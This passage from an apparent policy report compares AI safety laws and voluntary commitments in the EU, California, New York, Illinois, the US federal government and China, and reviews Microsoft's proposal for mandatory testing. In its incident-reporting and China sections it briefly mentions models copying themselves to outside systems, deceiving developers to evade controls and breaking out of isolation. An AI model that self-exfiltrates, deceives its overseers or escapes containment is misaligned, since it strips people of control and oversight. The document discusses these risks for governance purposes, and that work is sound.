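| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to keep the models and their infrastructure adequately secure. It doesn't specify what level of security is adequate. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice adds detail. Under the code, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and may proceed only if those criteria are met. Their safeguards must be robust against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Their security goals must name the attackers they are meant to protect against, including insiders and non-state outsiders.

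That last requirement is the closest these laws come to a minimum control target. It rules out a plan that ignores insiders, though it doesn't set how often the defences must succeed. The code is voluntary, but a developer that rejects it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

The code also requires developers to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The shortage of evaluators therefore weakens the law as well as the voluntary schemes.

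The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Developers must bring models released before August 2025 into compliance by August 2027.

California's SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer applies protections, secures its unreleased weights, uses outside assessors, and manages risks from internal use. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The law does not require developers to hire an auditor, and a developer can comply by accurately describing weak protections.

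Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are useful because public tests rarely cover internal use, but the state still depends on what the developer chooses to assess and include.

The fines are small for the largest companies. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The total fine in California would depend heavily on how the state counts violations, for example whether a monitor that stays off for a month counts as one violation or thirty. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

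The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this rule and brought the law close to California's. The amended law will create an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

Illinois has gone further on verification. Its SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires large developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the law. The audit would check procedure, so an auditor could confirm full compliance without testing whether any safeguard withstands an attack.

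### Reporting failures after release

Laws that leave the level of protection to developers can still require them to report when that protection fails. The EU's code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself to an outside system. New York will allow 72 hours for a safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

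California's law counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A theft that injures or kills no one might therefore go unreported to the state. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

These deadlines also start only when a developer learns of an incident or has reason to believe one occurred. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own models until weeks after the first warning signs. A strict deadline doesn't help if monitoring misses the incident, and a developer with poor monitoring will have fewer incidents to report.

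### Voluntary rules in Washington

The federal government has relied on agreements. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

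Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies aim to have independent board committees meet by the same date to review compliance.

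These dates are in an awkward order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards to audit against. The word "internal" also suggests that each company will write its own standards. The audits have no completion deadline, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The accord could still help if the auditors get good access and publish their findings, but the deadlines don't require either.

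Government testing is voluntary too. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* describes a June 2026 executive order that invites developers to share their strongest models with officials up to 30 days before launch. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government can't approve or block a launch under it. Before the order, Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving a Commerce Department office early access to their models. The Next Web reports that the office has no statutory authority and fewer than 200 staff.

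Outsiders also struggle to learn what the government does with this access. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reports complaints from technology companies and policy groups, and an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. The public has little reason to trust the result of a secret test, even though the test can help a developer repair a safeguard.

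### China's framework and Microsoft's proposal

National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is China's most recent general guidance. The committee, which writes cybersecurity standards, prepared it under the direction of the country's internet regulator. The framework sorts risks into those within AI systems, those from their use and those that spread to society, and pairs them with technical and administrative measures. Under the framework, developers and users should match protections to a system's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use. A new appendix covers the risks of AI agents.

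The framework warns that outsiders find it hard to audit the safety mechanisms of closed models, and that users can weaken or remove those of open models. It also cites reports of models that broke out of isolation and intruded on real systems. But it is guidance, and doesn't itself impose fines or require developers to reach a particular security level.

Since 2023, China has required companies whose public AI services could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. China's 2024 technical requirements for these services also set numerical targets. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of a set it should answer. No American or European law discussed here is that exact about a deployment measure. However, the Chinese targets mainly concern illegal and politically sensitive content, so a model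 could meet them and still be poorly protected against a skilled person seeking help with a weapon.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, in addition to testing by developers and independent third parties. Governments would also set standards for safety and robustness, so developers could no longer decide for themselves how much protection is enough. Legislation would give governments authority in advance to demand further safeguards and, if necessary, to restrict access to computing power.

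Tests before release would come too late for dangers that arise during training or internal use. Microsoft partly addresses this by proposing graduated limits on autonomous AI research and an externally controlled "safety brake" that could pause or shut down high-consequence systems. Governments would also need far more expertise than most now have. Microsoft wants them to build on practices already emerging in the industry and to involve its experts from the start. That would save time, but regulators who copied those practices too closely would write the industry's vague thresholds into law.
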